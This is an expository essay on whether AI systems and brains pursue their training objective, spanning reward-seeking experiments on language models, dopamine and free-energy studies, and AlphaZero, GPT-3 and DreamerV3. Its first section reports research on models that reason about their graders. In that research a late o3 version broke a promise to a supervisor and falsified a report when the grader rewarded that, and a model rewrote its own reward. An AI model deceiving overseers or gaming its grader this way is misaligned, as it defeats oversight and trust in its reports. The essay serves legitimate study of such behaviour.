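In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level, as skilfully as before. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made this mistake much rarer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions this experiment alongside a pneumonia detector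 that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray.

Turner's conclusion depends on the kind of agent. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection by the writer Gwern, who thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Gwern is clearly right about agents such as AIXI, which choose actions by comparing the rewards they predict. Turner was mainly discussing policy gradients, which only make successful actions more likely. Developers often train language models with such methods.

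But unlike the CoinRun agent and the litter robot, a language model has already been trained on text about reward, graders and AI training before its own reinforcement learning begins. It can therefore reason about what a grader will score highly from early in reinforcement learning, and if this reasoning leads to high scores, training will strengthen it. Turner has since accepted this and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022.

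### Models that reason about their graders

In reinforcement learning for coding, the *grader* is usually an automatic process that runs tests on the model's program and gives it a score. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend, from *reward-seeking*, which means working out what would earn a high reward and acting on it. A model can do either without the other:

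| | Behaves as intended | Exploits the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons about reward | could fake the test results but expects the grader to notice, so doesn't | expects faking to pay, so fakes them |
| Doesn't reason about reward | just writes a working program | a game-playing agent steers its boat in circles to collect points |

The two models that behave as intended can't be told apart by their behaviour. Langosco and colleagues could separate the coin from the end of the level by moving the coin. A grader is harder to separate in this way, so Højmark and colleagues' full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes a way to change what a model believes about its grader.

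Telling a model in a prompt what the grader rewards isn't reliable, because a capable model may respond as if it is being tested. One model, given a conflict between users and graders, chose the users on the grounds that graders would reward that choice. Højmark and colleagues instead trained each model on about 9,200 invented documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. In these documents, the grader rewards one style of code and another authority prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy of each model on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the models couldn't imitate an example.

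The test must present the authorities as disagreeing, because otherwise a model can infer that they agree. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership agreed, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns only what the grader likes could infer that users like it too.

If $R$ is the share of programs with some feature, such as double quotation marks, the measure of reward-seeking is

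$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

where $R_1$ comes from the copy whose grader rewards the feature and $R_2$ from the copy whose grader rewards the opposite. A model that ignores both authorities scores zero, and one that sides with the grader scores above zero.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model seemed to favour the grader slightly. The researchers attribute this partly to the model having learned its role poorly, which is plausible but leaves some doubt about how well the method detects loyalty to users.

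They then studied four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, whichever authority it conflicted with. This increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two. The models' preferences among the other authorities changed much less.

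The most worrying results concern honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. In one condition, the grader wanted the task finished and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other these preferences were reversed. The models broke their promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Grader wants the task finished | Grader wants honesty | $\Delta$ |
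|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Swapping the preferences multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early version and about 68 for the late one. Højmark and colleagues chose one transcript as a striking example. In it, the late version recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, then made the promise and broke it. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

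### How far this amounts to wanting reward

The CoinRun result supports Turner, but late o3 changed its actions to suit what it had learned about its grader, even when the company's leadership wanted the opposite. To pursue a goal, a system must represent an objective and act to achieve it, and late o3's behaviour meets much of this definition.

Behaviour alone can't show that the model represents its grader, but Højmark and colleagues also cite findings about the internal activity of Anthropic's models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads this activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although the prompt hadn't mentioned grading and the model hadn't written anything about it. In Claude Fable 5, researchers identified an internal representation of the grader and pushed the model's activity away from it. The model's behaviour changed, and it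 received less reward in training.

None of this shows that a model pursues reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues note that their measure doesn't distinguish such a model from one that pleases its grader for another reason, such as to avoid modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also take several similar motivations seriously, and that these carry different risks. Employees may similarly please a manager out of respect, for a bonus or to keep their jobs, and their behaviour may not differ until the manager leaves.

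Under Turner's stricter test, a reward optimiser should reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. In the closest experiment to this, from 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model through a series of increasingly serious kinds of cheating, then gave it a chance to rewrite its own reward. The model did so in well under 1% of trials. Late o3 doesn't clearly pass Turner's test either, because it was still finishing its tasks.

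A developer can deliberately make a model seek reward. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* that Anthropic did this to find out how badly such a model might behave without human intervention. Training a model to reward-hack can have a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to do so. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

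Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is evidence that reward-seeking isn't inevitable.

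Evidence about newer models is mixed, and much of it concerns cheating. Højmark and colleagues report that METR detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a later report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is good news about reward-hacking, but by Meinke's distinction, a model might have stopped cheating because it expects graders to catch it.

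### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The CoinRun agent needed more varied levels, and developers train language models on a great many different tasks partly to avoid such mistakes. But variety can also make reward-seeking more likely.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats reinforcement learning like natural selection. It predicts how a behaviour will spread based on how common the behaviour is beforehand and how large an advantage the reward gives it. The report compares predicted and actual gains in reward across 318 training runs, using a learning constant fitted to a single run.

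A simple example shows where variety comes in. Suppose a keeper teaches a squirrel tricks by giving it nuts. The squirrel can learn a separate habit for each trick, such as pressing the blue lever, or it can watch the keeper to work out what will earn a nut. At first it is 10,000 times as likely to use a habit. Both methods work equally well, and every round of training on a trick multiplies the weight of each method that works for it by $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1. After 200 rounds, divided equally among the tricks, the result depends on how many tricks there are:

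| Tricks | Rounds that strengthen each habit | Rounds that strengthen watching | Watching compared with a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 1/10,000 as likely |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 2.2 times as likely |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | about 6,600 times as likely |

Reward-seeking can outcompete task-specific strategies because training on every task strengthens it. *Physics of RL* studies this competition in a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training must be for it to dominate, and the relationship is close to a power law. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across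 many environments, including reward-seeking.

The argument is sound, but it applies to any general strategy. If a squirrel tried to do what the keeper *meant*, each trick it learned would strengthen that strategy too. As long as the keeper hands out nuts for exactly the right things, this strategy earns as many nuts as seeking nuts does, so training favours neither. Højmark and colleagues make the same point about graders and conclude that adding more tasks may not remove reward-seeking once it exists.

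Grader mistakes break the tie between seeking reward and doing what the developers meant. Suppose graders occasionally reward faked results, which gives reward-seeking an advantage of 0.001 per round on the same logarithmic scale. Its relative weight grows by a factor of only 1.2 over 200 rounds, but by nearly 500 million over 20,000 rounds. Real training is much messier, and developers can correct a grader once they notice its mistakes, but even a rare error can matter if training goes on long enough.

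### Consequences for the two claims

The claim that training on one objective is sufficient for intelligence still mostly holds, because it concerns which abilities a system develops, not which objective the system pursues. The CoinRun agent became good at running and jumping even though it pursued the wrong objective. But it didn't learn to look for coins, because its training never required that. The claim therefore requires training varied enough to separate the intended ability from whatever usually accompanies it. Reward-seeking doesn't count against the claim, since a model that learns how its grader works may well earn more reward and develop more abilities in order to do so.

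The claim that a trained system pursues its training objective has weaker support, especially for prediction. Cipher errors and hallucinations show that next-token training affects how a model answers, but not that the model acts to make text more predictable. Systems differ in whether they pursue reward. The CoinRun agent didn't, Olmo 3 showed no sign of starting to, and late o3 pursued something close to reward on at least some tasks.

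Developers can't tell whether a model pursues the objective it was trained on by checking that it behaves well. When late o3 had learned that its grader valued honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time, so it would have scored well on an honesty test under those conditions.

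## Tests on animals, people and cultured neurons

Nobody has a record of a brain's training objective, so neuroscientists infer it from how brain cells respond and from what animals and people choose. The best-known evidence for reward maximisation concerns dopamine, a chemical that certain midbrain neurons release. The evidence for free-energy minimisation comes mainly from human choices and neurons grown in a dish.

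### Dopamine as a reward prediction error

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons with a quantity from reinforcement learning, the *temporal-difference error*:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $V(s)$ is the return that the agent expects from state $s$. Suppose a bell rings shortly before a squirrel gets a nut worth 1, and ignore discounting. At first the squirrel expects nothing, so the nut produces an error of 1. After some practice, the bell raises the expected return from 0 to 1, so the error of 1 now comes at the bell, and the nut produces none. If the nut doesn't come, the error is −1.

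Monkeys' dopamine neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly, but once a monkey had learned that a cue came before the juice, they fired at the cue instead. If the juice then didn't arrive, their firing fell below its normal rate. *Addiction as a disorder of belief* concludes that dopamine tracks the error in predicting reward rather than the reward itself.

*Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* describes a stricter test, which used the animals' choices to measure how much they valued different amounts of juice. One gamble paid 0.5 or 0.8 ml and another paid 0.1 or 1.2 ml, so both averaged 0.65 ml, but the animals' choices implied that they valued the second more. A model that learned only from the recorded dopamine responses also gave the second gamble a higher value. Because the researchers measured value independently of the neurons, this is strong evidence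 that part of the brain learns from reward, though it doesn't show that the rest of the brain learns from the same signal.

### Looking back from a reward to its cause

The main challenge to this account is about how animals learn what leads to reward. A squirrel can learn how often a nut follows the bell, or it can wait until it gets a nut and then check whether a bell came before it. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose that the brain does the second. A squirrel that looks back can still work out what to expect, using Bayes' rule:

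$$p(\text{nut follows bell}) = p(\text{bell came before nut}) \times \frac{\text{rate of nuts}}{\text{rate of bells}}$$

If a squirrel hears 100 bells and finds 10 nuts in a day, and a bell comes before every nut, the backward association (from nut to bell) is 100%, but the squirrel should expect a nut after only 10% of bells. In this theory, dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to look for its cause.

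The two theories agree about the classic monkey experiments, so Jeong and colleagues designed 11 tests on which they disagree. They measured dopamine in mice, in the part of the brain where the evidence for reward prediction errors was strongest. All 11 results favoured the backward-looking theory, including these five:

| Test | Prediction from reward prediction errors | Dopamine response |
|---|---|---|
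| sugar water arrives at random, every 12 seconds on average | the response to sugar falls slightly with experience | rose |
| sugar arrives after a longer wait than usual | smaller than after a short wait | larger |
| the delay between a tone and sugar grows from 3 to 9 seconds | the response to the tone shrinks | no significant change |
| a second cue sounds while the mouse waits for the first cue's sugar | a dip | a rise, but a smaller one than for the first cue |
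| two cues come before sugar, and a laser suppresses dopamine from the second cue onwards | no learning, and a dip at the first cue | every mouse learned, and dopamine rose at the first cue |

The result with random sugar is especially hard to reconcile with the standard account. A mouse that has never had sugar water can't predict the first drop, so no later drop should produce a larger error. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they didn't need time to find out that they liked it.

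However, the temporal-difference error depends on what counts as a state, and Jeong and colleagues concede that they can't rule out every possible definition of a state. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) defend the standard account on this basis in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They trained 30 mice to expect water after an odour, then gave some of the mice extra water between trials. When the extra water came without warning, the mice licked less in response to the odour, and their dopamine response to it fell. When a second odour signalled the extra water, their licking in response to the first odour hardly changed, and their dopamine response to it fell much less.

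In both groups odour A now came before only half of the rewards, so a theory based on that fraction should predict the same fall in both. The temporal-difference account can explain the difference. Unannounced water makes the time between trials more valuable, so odour A raises the expected return by less. When an odour announces the extra water, a mouse has less reason to expect water between trials. But this explanation works only if the modeller represents the waiting time with the right states. One version, which assumed that the mouse times everything perfectly, wrongly predicted a fall in both groups. Qian and colleagues also trained neural networks with temporal-difference errors, and the networks developed similar states on their own, which partly answers the objection that the states were chosen to fit the data.

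Two papers from 2026 then added evidence for the backward-looking model. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave mice the same pairing of tone and sugar either about once a minute or about once every ten minutes. The first group needed 94 pairings on average to learn and the second needed 8.8, so both took about the same total time. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 pairings in the first group and 3.6 in the second. The backward-looking model predicts that the learning rate should be proportional to the time between rewards. Standard temporal-difference models can fit both groups by giving them different learning rates, but they don't predict this proportionality.

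Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) studied forgetting in mice in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*. Two tones were each followed by sugar half the time, until the researchers stopped giving sugar after the first tone. Some mice then heard only that tone, while others also kept getting sugar after the second. Both groups eventually stopped licking at the first tone. When it led to sugar again, the mice that had heard it alone relearned within a few trials. The others took as long as they had the first time, and 40% never relearned. The backward-looking theory predicts this result, because every reward not preceded by the first tone weakens the memory, whereas hearing the tone without a reward leaves the memory intact.

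Reward prediction errors could still explain this result if the mice that heard the tone alone treated this stage as a new situation and kept the old memory separate. To test this, the researchers gave a third group the same sessions with the first tone alone, and only later gave them sugar after the second tone. These mice also relearned slowly, although they had already had the chance to store the old memory separately.

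The standard account therefore has trouble explaining the effects of reward spacing and forgetting, while the backward-looking theory still has to explain the result with announced water. *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies* (Garr, Cheng and Jeong, 2024) also reports that a causal model fitted data from rats better than standard reinforcement learning. But the standard and backward-looking theories both treat rewards as a special kind of event that animals need to learn about. They disagree about the learning rule, so even conclusive evidence for the backward-looking theory would not favour prediction or free energy as the objective.

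### Teaching signals that ignore reward

Other dopamine signals are harder to fit into a theory based only on reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right for water depending on whether they heard mostly high or mostly low tones. They recorded dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a brain region that helps link sounds to movements. Dopamine there rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site, and hardly responded to water.

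The signal matched an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action the mouse took and how strongly it had predicted that action. If a mouse goes left after giving "left" a probability of 20%, the error is 0.8. If practice raises that probability to 95%, the error falls to 0.05. As expected, the dopamine response shrank during training and grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced the usual sound. It didn't change with the size of the reward. Stimulating dopamine release as the mice chose made them more likely to repeat the choice later in the session, although they showed no sign of finding the stimulation pleasant.

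In Greenstreet and colleagues' computer model, an agent that learned only from this signal never learned the task, because it started by choosing at random and the signal reinforced whatever it had already done. An agent that learned from reward prediction errors succeeded, and one that used both signals learned faster. The mice learned more slowly and less well after the researchers destroyed the dopamine neurons that supply this region. The study is good evidence that reward is not the brain's only teaching signal, but it also suggests that a signal based purely on prediction needs reward to get started.

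Dopamine can also track predictions about things that have no value. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine in rats reflected errors in predicting neutral cues as well as reward. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, researchers activated rats' dopamine neurons while the rats learned which events followed which. The rats learned to associate cues with the particular events that came next, but the cues didn't become valuable in themselves, although the simplest reward account predicts that they would.

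These results favour prediction as part of what the brain learns, although a defender of reward can answer that a good model of the world helps an animal get more reward. An essay in Asterisk suggests instead that evolution supplied many specialised training signals. In songbirds, for example, dopamine neurons respond when a young bird's note comes closer to its tutor's song, but the signal is suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. The flies' brains seem to keep these signals apart, although a theorist could still add them all together and call the total reward.

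### Dopamine as confidence

Supporters of active inference interpret dopamine as *precision*, or how confident an animal is that its plans will lead to what it prefers. In their models, the probability of choosing a plan with expected free energy $G$ is proportional to $e^{-kG}$, where $k$ is the precision. If $G$ differs by 1 nat between two plans, an agent with $k = 1$ picks the better plan 73% of the time, and an agent with $k = 3$ picks it 95%. *The anatomy of choice* argues that precision behaves much like the firing of dopamine neurons, even though the model contains no value function.

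This similarity makes the theory hard to test. A cue that predicts juice gives a monkey reason to be more confident and also produces a positive reward prediction error. *Scene Construction, Visual Foraging, and Active Inference* likens the way new observations change precision to the way the difference between expected and received reward drives dopamine.

Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2014), in *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes*, looked for brain activity that reflects precision. Their volunteers could accept a low offer or wait for a high one, at the risk of losing everything. An active-inference model fitted their choices better than utility maximisation did, and its moment-to-moment estimates of precision predicted activity in the midbrain. But a brain scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, not dopamine, and an offer that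 raises precision usually raises expected reward too.

Timing could help to separate the two theories, because a confidence signal should affect the present choice and a teaching signal should affect later ones. In Greenstreet and colleagues' mice, extra dopamine had no effect on the choice during which it was released, and the bias built up over the session. This favours a teaching signal, at least in the tail of the striatum. But *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* cites evidence that people react faster when more dopamine is available, so dopamine may signal confidence as well as teach.

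### Hungry students and mixed snacks

Human choices allow a more direct comparison of reward and free energy. In *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) asked 20 hungry students to make 300 choices between two lotteries. Each lottery contained one to four different snacks, all equally likely, and at the end each student received a snack from one of their chosen lotteries. The researchers used only snacks that the student neither loved nor hated. In half the choices, the two lotteries had nearly the same average appeal but different numbers of snacks.

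A utility maximiser has no reason to prefer a lottery among four equally good snacks to getting one of them for certain. But an agent that minimises the KL divergence between its expected outcomes and its goal distribution also favours higher entropy. If the four snacks are equally likely, the lottery has an entropy of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39 nats, while the certain snack has an entropy of zero. With a precision of 1, this agent should pick the lottery 80% of the time.

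The students' behaviour was similar. When the theories clearly disagreed, 75% of the students' choices were the ones that surprise minimisation predicted. The model with an entropy term fitted 15 of the 20 students better than the model without it, although for two of the 15 the difference was tiny. One student accounted for about two thirds of the model's total advantage, but the model also did better in a statistical comparison that limits the influence of outliers. In a second experiment, 19 people chose between sets of colours, knowing only that one colour from the chosen set would appear on a screen. They too tended to prefer larger sets.

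The result is good evidence that people like variety, but weaker evidence for active inference. A lottery between colours closely resembles the noisy screen in the maze. Expected free energy favours that screen only if the model treats the random outcome as a hidden fact worth learning. The experiment therefore supports the version of the theory that the researchers chose in advance and counts against another.

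Schwartenbeck and colleagues also accept that a utility model could include a bonus for variety, and they mention that people may like seeing more items on a screen. They reply that surprise minimisation requires such a preference, whereas a utility theorist has to add it. This gives surprise minimisation an advantage only over theories with no such bonus. *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization* accordingly treats the finding as an extension of utility maximisation. Reward theorists can also add a term with the opposite effect. *Surprise Acts as a Reducer of Outcome Value in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Sumiya and Katahira, 2020) presents a model in which surprise makes an outcome less valuable, so people learn to avoid unpredictable options.

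### Slot machines and fair comparisons

In a *bandit* task, an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. It has to decide when to stop exploring and keep playing the best machine it has found. "An Empirical Evaluation of Active Inference in Multi-Armed Bandits" (2021), by Dimitrije Marković and colleagues, compared active inference with two leading bandit algorithms in simulations. Active inference did worse in the long run when the payouts stayed the same, but substantially better than both when the best machine changed from time to time. The simulations did not test whether people or animals use active inference.

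Tests on brains should also compare active inference with a strong reinforcement-learning agent. In *Active inference*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) simulated agents crossing a frozen lake without any reward. The active-inference agent explored to improve its model of the lake, while a simple reinforcement-learning agent that didn't track its own uncertainty did not. But a reinforcement-learning agent that did track its uncertainty behaved much like the active-inference agent. If an animal explores where the simple agent would not, this may only show that animals track uncertainty, which a reward maximiser can also do.

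Mice seem to infer hidden states when they learn from reward. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning*, mice chose between two options while the better option switched at random. Models that used Bayes' rule to update beliefs about which option was better fitted both the choices and the dopamine release better than models that didn't. Here the inference helps the animal predict reward, so the result supports combining Bayesian inference with reward maximisation more than it supports either alone.

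*Surprise-minimization as a solution to the structural credit assignment problem* compares a surprise-minimising model of people's choices with four alternatives, using a task that involves several bandits at once. None of the alternatives could infer which decision had led to which reward. The comparison can therefore show that people make such inferences, but not that they do so to minimise surprise.

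In "The Empirical Status of Predictive Coding and Active Inference" (2024), Rowan Hodson, Marishka Mehta and Ryan Smith reviewed the evidence for both theories. They found modest support for predictive coding, though some of the positive results also fit models in which signals travel only upwards from the senses. Active-inference models usually fitted behaviour reasonably well, but most studies used them to describe differences between people or groups, and few compared them formally with other kinds of model.

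*Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns to visit four places in a fixed order and quickly adapts when the places move. Parts of the agent behave like cells found in the frontal cortex of rodents doing the same task, including cells that track progress towards a goal. In the navigation task, however, the researchers compared its performance with that of other active-inference agents and an agent that chose its goals at random. A reinforcement-learning agent with the same ability to learn the order might have done equally well.

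### Paying for useless information

An agent that cares only about future reward should not give up any reward for information it can't use. In "Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Signal Preference for Advance Information about Upcoming Rewards" (2009), Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka let monkeys choose between two coloured targets. Both led to a large or a small drink with equal probability. One target produced a cue that revealed the size of the drink a few seconds early, while the other produced an uninformative cue. The monkeys soon chose the informative target nearly every time. Dopamine neurons that responded to the prospect of a drink also responded to the prospect of information. In later experiments, monkeys gave up some water for such information, and people have given up money to learn the result of a lottery early.

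These experiments count strongly against a reward maximiser that values only drinks or money. Expected free energy predicts the preference, because the cue provides $\ln 2$ nats of information whether or not the monkey can act on it. A reward that includes a bonus for information gain also predicts it. The two explanations can assign the same value to every option, in which case no choice can distinguish them.

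Experiments can test whether information itself is the attraction. A lottery with a 20% chance of winning has the same entropy as one with an 80% chance, so learning the result early removes the same amount of uncertainty. An agent that valued only information would pay the same amount to learn either result. But in "Valuation of Knowledge and Ignorance in Mesolimbic Reward Circuitry" (2018), Caroline Charpentier and colleagues found that people chose knowledge more often when the outcome was likely to be good, and ignorance more often when it was likely to be bad. Activity in brain areas associated with reward showed a similar bias.

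A natural explanation is that people enjoy looking forward to a win and dread a loss. This explanation favours reward over information gain if reward includes the pleasure of anticipation. Active inference could also account for the bias by adding "feeling hopeful" to the goal distribution, just as a reward theorist adds it to the reward.

### Neurons that play Pong

Neurons in a dish have no hunger or dopamine system, so researchers can use them to study free energy without the usual rewards. In "In Vitro Neurons Learn and Exhibit Sentience When Embodied in a Simulated Game-World" (2022), Brett Kagan and colleagues grew human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Electrical pulses indicated where the ball was, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received a brief, regular burst of stimulation after a hit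 and four seconds of random stimulation after a miss. The researchers reasoned that if neurons act to make their input more predictable, they should learn to hit the ball.

The cultures' rallies grew longer within a 20-minute session, and they did better than cultures that received no such feedback. They still played badly, but any improvement is interesting because the cells received no obvious reward.

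The Pong experiment is only weak evidence for free-energy minimisation, however, because the regular and random bursts differed in more than predictability. The random stimulation lasted 40 times as long and used a higher voltage, so the cells may have changed their behaviour to escape strong stimulation, or just because it disrupted whatever connections had produced the miss. There is a precedent in "Learning in Networks of Cortical Neurons" (2001), in which Goded Shahaf and Shimon Marom stimulated cultures until they gave a chosen response and then stopped. The cultures learned to respond sooner, although the experiment didn't compare predictable with unpredictable input. A better test would match the two kinds of feedback in length and strength and vary only their predictability.

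Most of the public criticism was about terminology, which doesn't affect whether the cells were minimising surprise. A large group of neuroscientists led by Fuat Balcı objected in 2023 that the results didn't justify the words "sentience" and "intelligence". Kagan and colleagues replied that they had defined sentience narrowly, as responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, and called for agreed terms.

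### A prediction about connections

In "Experimental Validation of the Free-Energy Principle with In Vitro Neural Networks" (2023), Takuya Isomura and colleagues tested a more exact prediction. They stimulated cultures of rat neurons through 32 electrodes, using patterns that mixed two hidden sources. Sixteen electrodes followed the first source 75% of the time and the second 25% of the time, and the other 16 did the reverse. When only the first source was on, about 12 electrodes in the first group and 4 in the second were active. An observer who saw enough patterns could work out that two sources produced them.

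Over 100 sessions, some neurons came to respond mainly to one source and some to the other. The researchers used data from the first ten sessions to infer the network's generative model, then calculated how its connections would change if the changes lowered variational free energy. The later changes agreed well with the calculation. The team also used drugs to make the neurons more or less excitable, which in the theory corresponds to changing their prior beliefs about the sources. Both kinds of drug disrupted the inference as predicted.

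This is the strongest of the free-energy experiments, because the researchers fixed the objective early, predicted new data and intervened on a quantity in the model. But its scope is narrow. The prediction relied on Isomura and colleagues' earlier proof that, for one class of simple networks, a standard rule for strengthening connections between neurons that are active together also lowers free energy. A neuroscientist could make the same predictions from that rule without using the concept of free energy.

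The cells also could not influence the stimulation, so the experiment tested perception and learning without action. In that setting, lowering free energy is much like training a language model, so the result supports prediction about as much as it supports free energy. The experiment does not show what the cells would have done if they could have turned the stimulation off.

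## What AI systems trained on a single objective can do

AI systems offer the most direct test of the claim that training on one objective is enough to produce intelligence, because developers can choose what a system optimises, whereas nobody can raise an animal on a single objective. A fair test also has to account for whatever part of the solution the designers supplied.

### Reward alone: AlphaZero

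AlphaZero is still the standard example of learning from reward without human examples. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it the rules of chess, Go or shogi (Japanese chess) and let it play against itself, starting with random moves. Its only reward came at the end of each game: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

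In chess, AlphaZero overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. The fully trained version then played Stockfish 100 times, winning 28 games and drawing the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, and during training it discovered all 12 of the most common human openings. (Critics thought the match conditions handicapped Stockfish. In a longer match that the team published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 out of 1,000.)

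Reward was AlphaZero's only goal, but much of its learning was prediction. For each position, the network gives every move $a$ a probability $p_a$ and estimates the result of the game, $v$. A search then uses the network to look ahead and chooses moves with frequencies $\pi_a$. Training lowers

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the actual result and the last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. The middle term is a cross-entropy loss, like a language model's, except that the network predicts the moves its own search chose instead of words that people wrote. Because the search looks ahead, its moves are usually better than the network's first guesses. Learning to predict them improves the network, and a better network improves the next search.

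The team used the same algorithm and nearly the same settings for all three games. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls this surprising, since the strongest chess and shogi programs had relied on game-specific methods. But AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game. The chess network accepted only chess positions and output only chess moves, and its training rewarded no other ability.

Chess is unusually suitable for trial and error. Its rules are exact, so AlphaZero could work out the consequences of any move without playing it. In self-play, the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so wins never become too rare or too easy to learn from. AlphaZero's narrow abilities are consistent with the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which predicts broad abilities only in rich environments. But AlphaZero does show that a system can be extremely good at earning reward without general intelligence.

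### Prediction alone: base models

Base models can do a much wider range of tasks. In "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-3, which they had trained only to predict the next token. Given a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3 could translate, answer 71% of the questions in a trivia test and add three-digit numbers correctly 80% of the time. Its skill at arithmetic was shallow, though, and it got only 9% of five-digit sums right.

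"GPT-4 Technical Report" (OpenAI, 2023) compares the model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base model averaged 73.7% and the final model 74.0%, so nearly all the ability those exams measure came from next-token prediction.

Multiple-choice exams suit a base model because the text that follows a question is usually an answer. In other settings, a base model may respond to a question with more questions, as if continuing a worksheet, so a person who wants help has to write a prompt whose most likely continuation is that help. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of GPT-3, even though GPT-3 was more than 100 times as large.

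Recent base models are also a less pure test of prediction than GPT-3 was. According to Alibaba's technical report on its Qwen3 models (2025), the company used earlier Qwen models to write trillions of tokens of the training text, including textbooks and answers to questions. Some of those earlier models had been trained with reinforcement learning. A network trained only to predict can therefore pick up habits that reward produced in another network. Human writing also contains the results of trial and error, such as recipes that cooks revised after failed attempts, so a network trained on next-token prediction can benefit from people's trial and error without doing any of its own.

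### Prediction and reward together: Dreamer

DreamerV3 uses prediction and reward maximisation to train different parts of one agent. Its world model learns to predict observations and rewards. Its actor chooses actions and its critic estimates the return, and both learn from short sequences of events that the world model generates.

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, ran DreamerV3 with the same settings on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes. It did better than a wide range of specialised algorithms. In the game Minecraft, it became the first agent to collect diamonds without human examples or a graded series of lessons. Getting a diamond requires finding or making 12 items, and takes an experienced player about 20 minutes. Every DreamerV3 agent got one within 100 million steps,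 although the researchers made blocks easier to break.

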